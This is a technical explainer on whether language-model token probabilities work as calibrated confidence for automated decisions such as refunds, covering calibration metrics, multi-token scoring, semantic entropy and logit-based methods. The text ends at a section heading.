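# Token probabilities as uncertainty signals for language-model decisions, and how well they are calibrated

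## What do a language model's output probabilities mean, and when are they calibrated?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Most people see only the resulting text, but programmers can often read the probabilities too. Many treat them as the model's confidence and write software that acts when the probability is high and stops or asks a person when it is low.

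A customer-service agent can be a language model connected to tools that issue refunds or send messages. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on training a fast model for such an agent's choices, gives the example of a damaged-parcel complaint with two photos attached. The desired output is one probability for each option: 0.64 for refunding, 0.21 for replacing, 0.11 for escalating and 0.04 for asking for more information. A company might let the agent refund on its own whenever that option scores above 0.6. Whether this rule is sensible depends on what 0.64 means. If a refund is right in about 64 of 100 such cases, the company can work out what the rule will cost. If it is right in only 40, the company will pay more wrong refunds than the score implies, with no error message to alert it.

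Systems built only for this purpose are called typed decision models. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines them as systems that take a description of a situation and a list of options, both supplied by the caller with each request, and return a probability for each option and no free text. An ordinary chat model can do the same job if the software reads its probabilities at the right place.

### From raw scores to probabilities

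A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative or larger than one, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the token with the largest logit gets the highest probability.

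In the parcel case each option has a one-letter code, and the prompt ends just where the letter should come. The whole choice then rests on one decision token: "A", "B", "C" or "D". The software can apply softmax to those four logits alone and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. For K options with logits z₁ to z_K, *StartLux-Decision* (2026) gives the probability of option k as

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

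where T is the temperature, a positive number that divides every logit before softmax.

Suppose three options have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. (The last two sets sum to 1.01 because of rounding.) The top option stays the same, but its probability ranges from 0.51 to 0.87 with the same model and question, so a threshold of 0.6 means little unless the temperature is fixed. Programmers mostly use temperature to make generated text more or less varied, but they can also fit it to data so that the probabilities match how often answers are right.

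Entropy condenses the spread of a distribution into one number. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the products and reverse the sign:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

It is zero when one option has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K options are equally likely. For the three options above, the entropy is 0.83 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2, against a maximum of 1.10. (With logarithms to base 2 the same values are 1.20 and 1.47 bits.)

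Some systems turn entropy into a confidence score, which can easily lead to errors. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, examined Laya, an open decision model that returns two confidence scores with each reply. One is the top probability. The other is an entropy score, 1 − H / ln K, which is one when the distribution is fully concentrated and zero when it is flat. For the parcel, the top probability is 0.64 and the entropy score would be 0.29. On 1,040 test items, Laya was right 68.8% of the time, while its top probability averaged 0.718 and its entropy score averaged 0.469. The two scores were almost equally good at identifying which items to trust, but only the top probability was roughly equal to the actual accuracy on average, and a threshold chosen for one score does not carry over to the other.

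### What calibration requires

Being "the right size" has an exact definition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a predictor perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to the standard the statistician Philip Dawid set for good forecasters in 1982. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. The refund for one damaged parcel is either right or wrong, so its confidence of 0.64 can be judged only together with other cases that scored about the same.

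Checking calibration requires a confidence score and a right-or-wrong verdict for each prediction, which most benchmarks already supply, but developers seldom publish the results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

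There is a practical obstacle too. Confidence is a continuous quantity, and a value such as 0.6437 may occur once in a whole test, so nobody can count how often predictions at exactly that value were right. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Here are ten invented predictions, seven of them right, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
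|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 (confidence too low) |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 (confidence too high) |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 (confidence too high) |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.14

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents. In this example, the point farthest from the diagonal represents two answers.

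### Why a calibrated score can be useless

Another model could assign 0.7 to each of its ten answers and also get seven right. Its ECE would be zero, which is better than that of the model in the table. But its probabilities would not help in deciding which answers to check, because any threshold would accept or reject all ten.

This model lacks ranking, or discrimination, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting half. The ten predictions in the table form 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, of which 18 are wins and 3 are ties, so AUROC is 19.5 / 21, or 0.93.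 For the model with a constant 0.7, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The table's predictions score 0.112 and the constant model 0.21. A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from:

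Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each bin lies from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and at 70% it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the table, the sum is 0.037 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.112. For the constant model, it is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, because the model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

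Some papers compute the Brier score over all the answer options rather than over whether the model's answer is correct, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses the all-options version, in which scores range from 0 to 2 and assigning equal probability to four options gives a score of 0.75.

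Real models show the same conflict between measures. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals from small open models on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The models' stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.033, but was the worst of the signals at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question had an ECE of 0.068, but it had twice the resolution of stated confidence and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.50.

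A high AUROC can also be misleading. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score that depends only on how hard each question is. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an ECE of 0.01. Such a score is good for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it cannot help an agent choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score.

How much ranking matters in practice depends on the error rate one can tolerate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.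 At an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%. Good calibration lets an operator estimate this loss but does not reduce it.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it. Changing the temperature preserves the order when every question has two options and the score is the top probability, but it can change the order when questions have three or more options. For example, at temperature 1, a question with logits 2, 1.9 and −10 has a top probability of 0.52, while a question with logits 1, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.58. At temperature 2, these probabilities become 0.51 and 0.45, so the first question now ranks higher.

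### How the grouping changes the error

The ECE of 0.14 in the table was computed with three bins. The same predictions give a lower ECE with two bins or one, because underconfidence and overconfidence cancel when they fall in the same bin. With two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for everything above, the eight predictions at 0.8 and 0.9 share a bin. Their mean confidence is 0.85 and their accuracy is 0.875, and the ECE drops to 0.10. With a single bin, the ECE is the difference between the overall mean confidence of 0.76 and the overall accuracy of 0.70, which is 0.06.

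Wide bins can therefore only hide error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives the general result for a version of ECE that squares the gaps: with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error and can fall far below it. With limited data, ECE can also overstate the error, because accuracy in a small bin is noisy and every chance deviation counts as a gap. Even a perfectly calibrated model then gets an ECE above zero. Khan and Misri simulated such a model and found that in 95% of runs its ECE stayed below about 0.05 for a group of 681 items and below 0.20 for a group of 25. A reported ECE of 0.10 would thus suggest miscalibration in the larger group but could be due to chance in the smaller one.

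The number of bins can also affect ECE enough to change a comparison. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidence was almost always one of a few values, such as 95 and 100. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With 10 bins, the probe's ECE was 0.034, nearly the same as the 0.033 for worded confidence. With 15 bins, the probe was clearly worse, at 0.050 against 0.037.

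Mixing different kinds of question is a more serious problem for anyone who sets thresholds. Khan and Misri measured an ECE of 0.073 for Laya over all 1,065 test items, which looks acceptable. When they grouped the items by question type and number of options and averaged the ECE across groups, it was 0.143. On questions with twelve options, Laya's mean confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy 72.2%, while on questions with three to five options it was slightly underconfident. The items were synthetic and labelled by a language model, so the exact values are a poor guide to other data. But in any mixed test, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. A company that sets a threshold for refunds needs to know how well calibrated its agent is on refund decisions, which may be far from the average over everything the agent does.

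### The probability of a string and the probability that it is right

When a model answers in words instead of choosing a single letter, it spreads its probability over different phrasings of the same answer, so the probability of a piece of text can differ a good deal from the chance that the text is correct.

One reason is that a fact can be worded in many ways. As Lin and colleagues note, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" express the same answer, but a model divides probability among them because they are separate strings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", which mean the same for the patient. Rewording the prompt without changing its information might shift these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most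 likely phrase would change, but the total for "urgent" would still be 0.60. Dixon treats this total as a measurement of language, not as the chance that the patient's condition is urgent. To estimate that chance, a further step must relate the total to known cases, which in the example gives 0.51.

A string's probability also depends on its length, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a string probability of about 0.35, even though each token was highly probable. Software usually reports log-probabilities, the logarithms of these numbers, because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many small factors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also points out that if the options are phrases, their probabilities need not add up to one, since the rest belongs to everything else the model could have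 written.

A string's probability also depends on its style. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats that probability as the joint product of the string's message and its grammatical form, so a true statement in clumsy English can score below a false one in good English. Probabilities also reflect what people choose to write down. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, mention earlier findings that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely state the colour of a yellow one. A model could therefore match its training text perfectly and still mislead anyone who used its probabilities to estimate how common green bananas are.

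Using one-letter codes for answers keeps different wordings of the same answer from competing for probability and removes the effect of answer length, but it doesn't show whether training encouraged the model to make the probability of "A" equal the chance that A is right.

### What each stage of training rewards

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the real next token. Guo and colleagues recall the standard result that the expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Pretraining therefore rewards calibration about what people write. This is the same as calibration about the answers when a page of exam questions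 is followed by a correct answer key, but not when the page contains confident guesses.

The result also concerns the expected loss, while training uses a finite sample. Guo and colleagues studied image and document classifiers and found that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. Accuracy on new examples may keep improving while the probabilities get worse.

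Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. It teaches the model to answer a request, whereas a model that has only been pretrained would continue the text. Because the people who build these sets keep only helpful responses, the probabilities now describe what a good assistant would write.

In preference tuning, people or another model choose the better of two responses, and training shifts probability towards the preferred one. Often a separate reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores new responses. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

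In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of actions, the outcome is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a reward model, as in many forms of preference tuning, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or tests code.

Rewarding a model for being right pulls its token probabilities away from calibration. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the model earns a point for each correct call. A model that writes "heads" with probability 0.7 and "tails" otherwise is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of tosses, while one that always writes "heads" is right on 70%. The reward therefore favours always writing "heads", which gives that token a probability of 1.0 even though its chance of being right is 0.7. Wagner and Abend conclude that the overconfidence researchers keep finding in instruction-tuned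 models is not a malfunction, and that reading these probabilities as chances of being right is a category error. They propose having the model write its probability as part of the answer.

The argument about such a reward is sound in the limit, but how far a real model moves toward that limit has to be measured, because the penalty holds it back and training stops early. The proposed alternative also has problems. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for their confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as one of five verbal labels. The two reports were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.13), although none of these models had more than seven billion parameters and larger ones may do better.

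Developers can also train a model explicitly for calibration. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Laya's code does this with a reward made from strictly proper scoring rules. A model can optimise its expected score under such a rule, of which the Brier score is one example, only by reporting the true probabilities. Yet on twelve-option questions, the released version of Laya averaged 0.947 confidence and got only 72.2% right. Some of this overconfidence may come from the released software rather than the training, because the software divides the logits for those questions by a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution.

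## How are token probabilities turned into confidence in a decision?

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a company that automates refunds wants the probability that a decision is right. If the decision fits in one token, a single division converts token probabilities into an estimate of that probability. Longer answers need a rule for combining many token probabilities, and two reasonable rules can rank the same pair of answers differently.

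### One decision token

Suppose the prompt about the damaged parcel ends where the letter should come, and the model gives "A" (refund) a probability of 0.48, "B" (replace) 0.12 and the rest of its vocabulary 0.40. The raw confidence in a refund is 0.48. Software can also renormalise, which means dividing by the total for the allowed options:

p(k | one of the options) = p(k) / [p(1) + … + p(K)]

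Dividing an option's probability by the total for all the options gives 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, the same as applying softmax to the option logits alone. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space, and their probabilities should be added before this division. The total should also be kept, because if the options share only 0.02 of the probability, a renormalised 0.80 describes a choice the model would almost never have made, perhaps because it was about to write a refusal or a question.

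Even with the probabilities settled, products report different numbers as "confidence". Jev, a commercial decision model available only through an online interface, returns neither the top probability nor an entropy score. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, it returns

(K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

where p_max is the top probability. The result is zero when all K options are equally likely and one when a single option has everything. For the parcel in the previous section, with a top probability of 0.64 among four options, it is 0.52, while the entropy score is 0.29. As long as the number of options stays the same, Jev's score puts cases in the same order as the top probability, and any threshold can be converted. A threshold of 0.6 on the top probability becomes 0.47 with four options and 0.20 with two.

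With three or more options, entropy can't be converted into top probability, because the two can rank decisions differently. For example, the distribution (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) has a higher top probability than (0.50, 0.50, 0), but its entropy is also higher, 1.03 against 0.69, so an entropy score ranks it as less certain.

### Answers of several tokens

Let an answer have T tokens, and let p_t be the probability of token t given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the agent could write "Replace it", with two tokens at 0.7 each, or "Refund the full £40", with four tokens at 0.95 and one, the amount, at 0.5. (The splits into tokens are invented.)

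| Score | Formula | "Replace it" | "Refund the full £40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × … × p_T | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Length-normalised product | (p₁ × … × p_T)^(1/T) | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Average probability | (p₁ + … + p_T) / T | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Minimum | smallest p_t | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T] | 1.43 | 1.20 |

The product and the minimum favour the replacement. The other three favour the refund because its four easily predicted words dilute the effect of the one token on which it could go wrong. But the product also penalises an answer for being long, so neither ranking is right in general.

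Perplexity is one divided by the length-normalised product of the token probabilities, and the average log-probability is the logarithm of that product. All three always rank answers by confidence in the same order, although papers often list them as separate methods.

Mean token entropy requires more information, because it depends on the whole distribution at each position and not just on the token the model chose:

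H_mean = (H₁ + … + H_T) / T, where H_t is the entropy over the whole vocabulary at position t

If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats. If the other 0.5 is instead split evenly among fifty alternatives, the entropy is 2.65 nats. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the same in both cases. Some versions replace the plain average over tokens with a weighted one that counts tokens carrying the meaning more than filler.

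Experiments do not settle which score to use. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared the product with the average log-probability for five open models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SciQ. The product had the higher AUROC in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set, and the average did better only with Gemma-7B. The largest difference was 0.797 against 0.573. The marking may have helped the product, because an answer counted as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. Long answers to short questions tend to fail that test, and the product also tends to be lower for long answers.

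The minimum token probability can be a poor measure of confidence in full sentences, even though one wrong token can ruin an answer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, tested it with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The single lowest log-probability had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Averaging the 25 lowest log-probabilities gave 0.68, and averaging those of all tokens gave 0.66. The least likely token in a sentence is often a comma or a word with many acceptable substitutes, whose low probability does not indicate an error.

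### One answer in several wordings

All these scores describe one string, so they can understate confidence when a model merely splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". One response is to measure how spread out the model's answers are as a whole. The entropy over complete answers, called predictive entropy, is

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over every possible answer y

Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. Nguyen and colleagues sample ten and keep the K most probable. Any answer they leave out has at most the probability of the last one they keep, p_K, which gives a lower bound:

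H ≥ −ln p_K − Σ p_i ln(p_i / p_K), summed over the K answers kept

With K = 1, the bound equals the negative logarithm of the product. With the cut-off chosen for each model and dataset on about 100 validation examples, the bound outperformed the product in seven of the ten pairings and tied with it in the other three.

Predictive entropy still treats two wordings of "Paris" as disagreement. Semantic entropy, a method by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, groups answers by meaning first. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out the steps:

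1. Sample n answers to the same question and compute the product p(y_i) for each.
2. Divide each product by the sum of all n, so that they add up to one.
3. Put answers with the same meaning into one cluster, usually with a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another.
4. Add up the probabilities within each cluster C_k and compute H_SE = −Σ p(C_k) ln p(C_k).

Suppose the samples are "Paris" (0.30), "It's Paris" (0.20), "The capital is Paris" (0.10) and "Lyon" (0.15). Rescaled to sum to 1, their probabilities are 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.31. Grouping the three Paris answers gives Paris 0.80 and Lyon 0.20, and the entropy falls to 0.50. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each cluster instead of their probabilities, so it needs only the generated text. Researchers also use grouped samples to test whether models that have only been pretrained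 are calibrated.

Repeated sampling takes the most computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling at the time of use. It computes semantic entropy in advance from ten samples per question, then trains a simple linear classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether the entropy will be high. This training doesn't need answers labeled as right or wrong, and one version of the classifier works before the model has written anything.

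A more serious problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy is then zero, the value that indicates the most confidence. Ma, Pan and colleagues looked at questions where all sampled answers had the same meaning. For Qwen3-8B on a Chinese question set, about 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong. In their other three pairings of model and dataset, the share was between 14% and 25%. On these unanimous questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.50 because every question gets the same score.

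Semantic entropy doesn't always beat scores that take less computation. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the plain product of a single answer's token probabilities had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all ten pairings. But they drew their samples with a search procedure that pushes answers to differ, which may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage because it measures disagreement among answers.

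### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True), a method from 2022, turns an answer of any length into a single-token decision. The model first answers the question. The software then puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the next-token probabilities:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" gets 0.08, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. An answer no longer automatically scores lower because it is long or could be worded in other ways. Developers can score a proposed tool call the same way, with the same model or a second one.

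P(True) is taken from the model's token distribution rather than from a percentage the model writes down. It is still the model's judgement, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also lack the knowledge to mark the answer. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that the method adds the uncertainty of judging to the uncertainty of answering. In their tests on TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, but 0.65 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and 0.49 for Llama-3.2-3B.

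### What softmax discards

The scores so far start from probabilities, and softmax has already removed something from those. If a constant c is added to every logit, each exponential is multiplied by e^c, and this factor cancels in the division:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28. Ma, Chen and colleagues argue that the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, matters because it reflects how much evidence the model gathered in training. They imagine one question that appeared three times in training, with answers a, b and c, and another that appeared 3,000 times with the same three answers in equal shares. The model could give identical probabilities for both questions, despite having far more evidence about the second.

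They illustrate the complaint with LLaMA-2. When asked to name a president, the model gives its top candidate a probability of only 0.377, although it could name many correctly. It gives 0.828 to one answer about the ultimate fate of the universe, which physicists have not settled. Grouping answers by meaning would not fix the first case, because Obama and Lincoln are different answers. P(True) might, since the model judges only whether the proposed name is acceptable.

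Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at a position and treats them as amounts of evidence, α₁ to α_K. These become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions and becomes narrower as the evidence grows. The method computes two quantities, with α₀ as the sum of the α's and ψ as the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm:

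epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) = K / Σ(α_k + 1)

aleatoric uncertainty (several plausible continuations) = −Σ (α_k / α₀) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

For logits of 20 and 18, the epistemic uncertainty is 2 / 40 = 0.05, and for 30 and 28 it is 2 / 60 = 0.033. LogTokU thus separates two cases to which softmax gives the same probabilities. It multiplies each token's epistemic uncertainty by its aleatoric uncertainty, and treats an answer as unreliable when the product is high for its most uncertain tokens.

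The claim that training makes the level of the logits track evidence is the weak point. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change when all logits rise by the same amount. Ma, Chen and colleagues argue in an appendix that the evidence grows anyway. In their derivation, a training step raises the correct token's logit by η(1 − p), where η is the step size and p is the token's probability, and lowers every other token's logit by η times that token's probability. They conclude that the sum of the K largest logits cannot fall, but this holds only if the correct token is among those K. If it isn't, which is most likely when the model lacks knowledge, the same step lowers the sum.

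Over the whole vocabulary, the changes to the logits add up to zero. Two questions that begin with the same sum of logits and end with the same probabilities must therefore end with the same logits. So under these update rules, 3 and 3,000 exposures could not produce equal probabilities but unequal logits. Real training changes weights that all questions share, so the sum can drift, but nothing in the loss makes the drift track the amount of evidence. Ma, Pan and colleagues, whose first author also led the LogTokU work, concede that logits behave like a measure of evidence only because of how developers initialise and regularise networks.

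Treating logits as counts also distorts the comparison between options. If two options have logits of 20 and 18, the model's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, but the mean of a Dirichlet distribution with those values as evidence is 0.53 and 0.47, nearly a tie. The aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.68, close to the 0.69 of an even split, whereas the entropy of the model's probabilities is 0.37.

LogTokU's derivation is shaky, but its scores can still be useful. On TruthfulQA, LogTokU had a higher AUROC than token entropy for all six LLaMA models that Ma, Chen and colleagues tested, by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. When they graded answers with a language model instead of text similarity, the lead was 0.4 to 5.8 points. The lead also depended on averaging over only the least reliable tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, averaging over all tokens reduced it from 7.3 points to 0.3.

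*Semantic Energy* scores clusters of sampled answers by averaging the raw logits of their tokens. When all the sampled answers to a question agree, semantic entropy cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On these cases, Semantic Energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. However, the paper compared it only with semantic entropy. Ordinary log-probabilities also vary between unanimous answers, so the result does not show that the improvement came from information that softmax discards. Until someone compares raw logits with log-probabilities on these cases, raw logits are best treated as one more score to check on labelled data from the model in use.

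### Good ranking with very large calibration error

In June 2026, Ou and colleagues published a benchmark of 21 confidence methods on factual questions, school mathematics and programming. They used four small open models and DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed through its commercial API. The table gives results on TriviaQA when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Degree (Deg) measures how similar each sampled answer is to the others.

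| Score | Qwen3-4B: AUROC | Qwen3-4B: ECE | Llama-3.2-3B: AUROC | Llama-3.2-3B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (sequence probability) | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

For Qwen3-4B, perplexity and P(True) rank answers well, but the confidence they give differs from accuracy by more than 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator could therefore use either score to decide which answers to check first, but could not read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the answer is right.

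Some of these errors reflect the conversion to confidence as much as the model. Perplexity ranges from 1 upwards and entropy from 0 upwards, so each must be mapped to a number between 0 and 1 before its ECE can be calculated. A different mapping could change the ECE without changing how the scores rank the answers. P(True) is already a probability, so its error can't be attributed to such a mapping.

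The best method also differs between the two models. Token-based scores do best for Qwen3-4B, but for Llama-3.2-3B they are not far above guessing, while methods that compare sampled answers do well. Mean token entropy for Llama has the lowest ECE in the table but an AUROC of only 0.59. This combination of low ECE and low AUROC is also what made a constant confidence useless in the previous section. On average across seven measures and the four open models, Deg and a closely related method came first, and the plain product was the best of the methods that need only one answer.

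Ou and colleagues also report that larger models have lower average uncertainty and conclude that they tend to be better calibrated. This does not follow, because lower uncertainty improves calibration only if accuracy rises to match. In their own TriviaQA results, the ECE of the product fell from 0.52 to 0.22 between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B but rose from 0.29 to 0.52 between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. None of these open models has more than four billion parameters, so the values are a poor guide to the much larger models that companies use as agents.

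### What a commercial interface has to return

The scores a programmer can compute depend on what the provider's interface returns. The product, the minimum and perplexity need the log-probability of each token the model wrote. Renormalising needs a log-probability for every allowed option at the decision token, and mean entropy needs the full distribution at every position. LogTokU needs the raw logits, which Ma, Chen and colleagues noted in 2025 that most commercial models do not provide. Log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits, which is enough to renormalise the options or change their temperature, but they lose the logits' absolute values, so they cannot replace logits in LogTokU.

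An interface may return only the few most likely tokens at each position, so an option can be missing from the list. Suppose a question has options A to D and the interface returns five tokens: "A" at 0.62, "B" at 0.21, "The" at 0.05, "A" with a leading space at 0.04 and "I" at 0.03. These add up to 0.95, so the missing options, C and D, have at most 0.05 between them. Counting both "A" tokens, the renormalised confidence in A is between 0.66 / 0.92 = 0.72 and 0.66 / 0.87 = 0.76. A program that sets missing options to zero always reports the upper end. The difference could change a decision if the threshold is 0.75, but not if it is 0.6.

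Rounding also removes information. Jev's interface rounds its probabilities to two decimals, according to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. Both 0.9951 and 0.9999 become 1.00. If these probabilities are calibrated, the first means about one error in 200 decisions, and the second means one in 10,000.

When a model returns only text, without token probabilities, a programmer can still compare sampled answers or ask the model to state its confidence. Ou and colleagues used only the text output of DeepSeek-V3, so they could run just seven of the sixteen methods they had used on the open models. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.81 on school mathematics, but none exceeded 0.58 on TriviaQA.

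When a closed model's interface hides its logits, another option is to use logits from a different model. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses an open proxy model to reproduce the closed model's responses, then treats the proxy's logits as evidence, as LogTokU does. Ma, Chen and colleagues had warned against using LogTokU, their method, on distilled models, because training a small model to match a larger one's output probabilities erases the evidence in its logits. A proxy that learns from text may avoid this problem, but its logits can still be high for a token that the closed model chose by a narrow margin.

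## Are the probabilities calibrated after pretraining, and what does later training change?

A model pretrained only to predict text usually gives well-calibrated probabilities when it answers a question directly. Later training that rewards right answers or preferred responses usually makes it overconfident. Much of this change follows from what each kind of training optimises.

### Why log-loss rewards honest probabilities

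Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, also called log-loss, whose expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose, for example, that in some context the next token is "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and the model gives "A" a probability of p. Its expected loss is

L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The slope, −0.6 / p + 0.4 / (1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.6. The loss is 0.673 there, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 1.848 at p = 0.99. The loss rises steeply near p = 1 because a token with a probability of 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6 whenever it appears, which here is four times in ten.

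This is enough for a one-letter answer, where one token is the whole answer, but not for an answer in words. Training scores the model on the tokens of one wording, never on the total probability of all the wordings that mean, for example, "Paris".

### From tokens to meanings

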